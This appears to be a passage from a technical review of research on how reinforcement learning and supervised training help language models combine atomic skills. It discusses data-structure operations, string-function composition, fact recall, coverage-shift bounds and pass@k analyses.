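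Training on single operations usually improved performance on them. It helped only slightly on chains of insertions, and little or not at all on chains that mixed insertions and deletions, regardless of how often the task switched between the two. Training on combined tasks clearly improved performance on the chains, and it improved single operations about as much as training on those alone. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern on the mixed chains.

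The comparison favoured the model trained on chains, which practised 5 to 10 times as many operations in the same number of training steps because each training chain had as many operations as its structure had items. That could explain some of its lead, but not on segment trees, where every model was already nearly perfect at the single operations. The model that had practised only single operations still soon fell to almost zero accuracy on whole trees as the lists grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

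Training on combined tasks did not make up for a missing skill. After training on search trees that sort single numbers, the model improved only a little on k-d trees, which sort points in two dimensions and require a new way of splitting them. Training directly on k-d trees helped far more.

### Why a low error rate in exercises is not enough

He and colleagues explain the weak transfer with an upper limit on the failure rate. Call an operation together with its input a situation. Let ε be the model's error rate on the exercises, q(c) the share of exercises with situation c, and μₜ(c) the probability of meeting c at step t if all earlier steps were right. For a task with T steps,

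P(failure) ≤ C × ε, where C is the largest value of (μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)) / q(c) for any situation c.

The coverage factor C is large if the combined task often produces situations that were rare in the exercises, which is known as coverage shift. C multiplies the error, whereas Liang and colleagues' bound adds a term for this kind of mismatch.

As an example, take a model that makes ten insertions in a row. It never makes a mistake with short lists but gets 20% of insertions into long lists wrong. The list is short for the first five insertions and long for the last five:

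| Situation | Share of exercises | Error rate | Times in the chain | Times in the chain / share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 95% | 0% | 5 | 5.3 |
| Long list | 5% | 20% | 5 | 100 |

The error rate on the exercises is 0.05 × 20% = 1%, so the product rule predicts that 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the chains fail, but 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% actually do. The coverage factor is 100, so the limit on the chain failure rate is 100 × 1% = 100%, and the low error rate on the exercises does not rule out failure on every chain. If half of the exercises had long lists and the error rate were still 1%, the coverage factor would be 10 and the limit 10%.

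C is at least the number of steps if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake, so errors compound even when the exercises match the task perfectly. In a graph with branches, several steps can be ready at once, and the model has to choose one. No single-operation exercise contains such a choice, so even perfect accuracy on the exercises does not guarantee any level of accuracy on the whole task.

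The argument for transfer from combined tasks to single skills is simpler. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 5% of the combined tasks can't get the first operation wrong in more than 5% of them. It should do similarly well on exercises that resemble those first steps.

The limit assumes that the model makes the same errors in a given situation, whether that situation comes up in an exercise or partway through a longer task. He and colleagues call their guarantee optimistic for this reason. That assumption is in doubt for word problems, because Huang and colleagues' models multiplied differently when the prompt changed. Coverage shift can explain why a model fails at 448,228 × 949 after training on shorter numbers, but not why it leaves out the partial products.

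### Functions on strings

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled more tightly what the model had practised. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them names that don't reveal what they do. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters and func_15 puts brackets around each character. func_15(func_16("aab")) applies func_16 first, giving "ab", and then func_15, giving "«a»«b»".

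Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function alone. It answered questions with the function's definition in the prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of its correct answers with the definition removed. After that, it had to answer without the definitions. For reinforcement learning, the researchers split the functions into two sets, one for training and one for testing, so the model had practised the test functions only one at a time.

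Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. By the product rule, such a model should solve 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%, and almost no chains of three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on pairs, 27% on chains of three and about 15% on chains of four, although the model had trained on no chain longer than two.

Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, and also after practice on single functions, more than half of the answers ignored the combination altogether, for example by working out only one of the functions, and over 35% misunderstood how the functions were nested. After practice on pairs, no answer ignored the combination, 28.1% were correct, and 55% followed the right structure but made a mistake in one of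 the functions.

The fine-tuning exercises may have caused part of the original failure. An 8-billion-parameter model can presumably apply several described rules in turn, at least on short strings. But the fine-tuning gave it over 100,000 examples in which the answer ends after one function, much as Huang and colleagues' replayed problems taught their models to multiply in one step. Practice on pairs may then have restored an ability that the exercises had suppressed. One could check this by asking the model, before any fine-tuning, to apply three functions in turn, given their definitions.

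Longer chains also test two things at once, because the model must combine functions and keep going for longer than in training. Park, Kaur and Arora argue in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that studies often conflate the two. They use Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and track a model's success separately for each shape of solution. Two solutions can use the same count of numbers but nest the operations differently.

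Yuan and colleagues used Countdown too, to see whether practice on strings would help with an unrelated task. With the numbers 95, 14 and 18 and the target 99, a solution is 95 + 18 − 14. These are the scores on puzzles with three numbers:

| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Three-number Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Strings and basic Countdown | None | about 17% |
| Strings and basic Countdown | Single string functions | about 20% |
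| Strings and basic Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | near 0% |

Practice in combining string functions doubled the score on Countdown, a task that requires different skills and on which no model had reinforcement learning. On Countdown problems with four numbers, the model with this practice scored about 6%, while the other models solved almost none. Chen and colleagues' bridging examples, which combined different facts from those in the test, had a similar effect within a single kind of task.

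Yuan and colleagues take the last row as proof that the model must first have the new task's atomic skills. This is plausible, but the row is weak evidence for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already add and subtract small numbers, so its complete failure more likely came from an unfamiliar answer format or from forgetting during the string training.

### Facts from memory and facts from context

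The two skills in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, are less mechanical. For example, the model might have to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall from training who the business partner is. All the people are invented, so the model can't know them from pretraining.

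The tests differ in how familiar the questions are. Some use a sequence of relations that occurs in the combined training questions (such as business partner, then occupation), some recombine relations from those questions in a new order, and some include a relation that no training question used. The facts needed for the answer are always available. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where every round of reinforcement learning on combined questions used 12,800 of them:

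| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Seen sequences | Recombined relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills separately | None | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Both skills separately | Both skills separately | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Both skills separately | Combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Both skills and combined questions | None | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |
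| Combined questions only | None | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Reinforcement learning on the separate skills did not help, which agrees with the results on data structures and strings. Reinforcement learning on combined questions roughly doubled all three scores.

The researchers then trained models on only one of the skills, either recalling facts or reading them from the prompt. These models did far worse after the same reinforcement learning. Models trained instead on 10% or 20% of the combined questions also did far worse, although before reinforcement learning they had scored about the same as the model with both skills. Reinforcement learning achieved much less when the model had learned the skills less well, after 1,000 steps of supervised training rather than 2,000 or 3,000.

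From this, the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning creates new ways of combining skills if the model has the separate skills, and otherwise only amplifies what is there. Their own replication with a second model makes the contrast look less sharp. These scores are from before and after reinforcement learning on combined questions:

| Model | Supervised training | Seen sequences | Recombined relations | Unseen relations |
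|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Both skills | 26.8% → 82.0% | 26.9% → 66.7% | 22.4% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Combined questions | 71.9% → 79.3% | 60.2% → 67.4% | 26.1% → 33.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Both skills | 14.9% → 74.9% | 20.4% → 58.8% | 20.8% → 36.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Combined questions | 51.3% → 83.8% | 41.0% → 71.5% | 10.5% → 17.1% |

After direct training on combined questions, Llama gained over 30 points on recombined relations and finished well ahead of the version that had learned the skills separately. Learning the skills first had a consistent advantage only on unseen relations. That advantage seems solid, since over three training runs with Qwen, scores averaged 48.8% with the skills learned first and 31.5% without, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

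As in the string experiment, the errors shifted after reinforcement learning. The researchers located the first mistake in each answer to questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Before, 86% of these mistakes were in reading facts from the prompt, and they came on average 18.5% of the way through the solution. After, 70% were in recalling facts from training, and they came on average 71.8% of the way through. The model now mostly followed the right path but failed near the end because it lacked a fact. Further practice in recall would probably have helped it more after reinforcement learning than before.

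### Joined problems, tool calls and code

The same approach works with ordinary reasoning problems and larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training problems made by joining two existing ones, so that the model needs the answer to one problem in order to solve the next. The test joined three problems, and the scores are averages over eight attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | Reinforcement learning on the original problems | Reinforcement learning on joined pairs |
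|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the gain may come from learning to read these unusual joined prompts, but that would not explain why scores on standard tests also rose.

He and colleagues ran a pilot with tool calls, in which a model answers a request by writing function calls. A single skill is one call, such as looking up the weather in one city. Combined requests need several calls, either to the same function (the weather in several cities) or to different ones. They trained one model on 300 single-call examples and another on 300 combined requests. Again, only the model trained on combined requests did well on both kinds.

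This pilot is a weaker test than the data structures, because looking up the weather in Paris doesn't depend on the result for Rome. A model trained only on single-call requests may have learned to stop after one call. Counting the calls in its wrong answers would show whether that was the problem.

In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) favour training on parts of the job for coding agents, which work on a program over many steps. They broke agents' work on various tasks into small components, identified skills that the tasks share and designed auxiliary tasks to teach them. Success with this method would not necessarily contradict He and colleagues, because a "skill" here can already be a sequence of dependent steps. For example, an agent that practises finding the relevant part of a codebase has to search, read and decide where to look next. Comparing such results with those on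 data structures would require knowing how many dependent steps each auxiliary task contains.

### What reinforcement learning adds to supervised training

Training on combined tasks helps in all these experiments, but the researchers disagree on whether it has to be reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues trained a copy of their string model over several rounds on its own correct answers to the same pairs. It reached 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, further supervised training on the same 12,800 combined questions gave the best scores on seen sequences, but less than half the score of reinforcement learning on unseen relations.

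He and colleagues also compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on mixed chains of insertions and deletions. For the supervised training, they wrote solution templates by hand and had a program fill in the numbers. This worked well on chains about as long as those in training, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. However, the two models differed in how they set out solutions as well as in how they were trained. The supervised model had to adopt the templates' format, while the other could keep its own, including any habit of checking its work.

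Other results count against the claim that reinforcement learning is essential. Supervised training on a mixture of both skills and combined questions scored 43.3% on unseen relations, compared with 50.9% for reinforcement learning, and did slightly better than reinforcement learning on recombined relations. The researchers object that combined questions with solutions are hard to obtain in practice, but that difficulty doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Liang and colleagues' models also learned from written solutions alone to use held-out operations in chains, perhaps because those solutions recorded the complete state at every step.

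The failure of training on correct answers needs a separate explanation, because the model wrote those solutions itself. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found one in an artificial task where a program can check every step. A small transformer learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and had to reduce a long string to a single letter. For the harder strings, applying one rule at a time took more text than the model was allowed to write, so it needed shortcuts, such as combining these two rules to go straight from "bae" to "a".

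Both methods led the model to try shortcuts, but training on correct answers produced many more invalid ones. A correct answer can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and a model that learns to reproduce the answer learns the bad step as well. GRPO compares right and wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose that n of G answers are right, and that a certain kind of step occurs in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages shows that training favours the step in proportion to

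k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut occurs in 2 of the correct answers and 9 of the 12 wrong ones, the shortcut's rate among correct answers minus its rate among wrong ones is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the shortcut less likely. Training only on the correct answers would teach the model to imitate the shortcut, because two of them contain it.

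Something similar may have happened with the string functions. func_16 removes repeats, which leaves "abc" unchanged, so a model that ignores the function still gets the right result for that input. Training on correct answers would then reinforce the habit of ignoring a function, while reinforcement learning would also penalize that habit when it led to a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues' records of correct answers could show how often this happened.

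*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar advantage on older-style benchmarks, which use commands such as "jump twice". Rewarding only the final output improved generalization, especially for complex combinations.

### Creating an ability or amplifying one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

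1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts (p = 1%) has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and is almost certain to solve it within 1,024. If training raises p to 50%, the trained model does far better with one attempt (k = 1), but the two models do about equally well at k = 1,024. Curves that meet like this suggest that the original model could already find the solution.

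Yue and colleagues found such curves in 2025. Reinforcement learning often helped only at small k, and the original models were often better at large k, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) recounts. In a GSM8K example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 problems wrong with greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This was to be expected, since its single random attempts at these problems succeeded 23.5% of the time.

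More attempts did not let the original model catch up with the RL-trained one on tasks where it hardly ever succeeded. On chains of five functions, Yuan and colleagues' trained model led the original by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On chains of two, the gap shrank with more attempts, as usual. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, the model that had learned both skills separately stayed well below its RL-trained version even with 512 attempts, while the model that had trained directly on combined questions caught up with its RL-trained version by 32 attempts.

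Abdulsalam and colleagues found the largest contrast. They tested 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. Their original model solved none at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably with 16 attempts. With only 16 problems per level, the original model's true success rate could still be as high as 19% by the Wilson interval. But they got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, to simplify logical circuits. The shortcuts it learned also worked with other variables and in a pattern that training had never required.

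However, a lasting gap does not prove that the ability is new. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the original model makes the right move at each step with a probability of 10%. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so it has only a 1% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability at each step to 70%, the model succeeds 17% of the time on a single attempt and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,024. Training can therefore produce a lasting gap just by making moves more likely that the model could already make. The gap can also widen with k, as it did for the chains of five functions.

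This explains much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can amplify each move and still, in practice, create the ability to solve the whole problem. The effect on pass@k depends on how rare complete solutions were before training, which depends on the number of steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the compatible view that reinforcement learning makes success more reliable where a model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of the model's competence.

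In most of these experiments, the ability to combine skills seems to be amplified from something already present rather than newly learned. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, 50 combined questions were enough for a significant improvement with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. So few examples could hardly teach a procedure that the model had no basis for. Yin and colleagues combined two letter skills by merging models, without any combined examples. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' string task are more plausibly new, because the small transformer was trained from scratch on single rules and never saw a shortcut. Even there, what the model could discover depended on how its earlier training had arranged those rules into sequences.

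None of these studies shows reinforcement learning on combined tasks teaching a model an atomic skill it lacked, but such training can improve skills the model already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three functions improved accuracy on single functions by 43.7% over supervised training alone, even though neither training stage included single functions. It improved accuracy only slightly on combinations from the training set and much more on new ones.

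Huang and colleagues' models have not had this kind of training. Whether it would help them use partial products in word problems depends on how often a skill-trained model already writes them there. If 1% of its answers included partial products, about 15% of groups of 16 answers would contain an example, and GRPO would reinforce the method wherever it led to more correct results. If none did, GRPO would have no examples to reward, and a developer would first have to show the model some solutions rewritten to include them. Sampling a few thousand answers before reinforcement learning would show how often the model uses the method.
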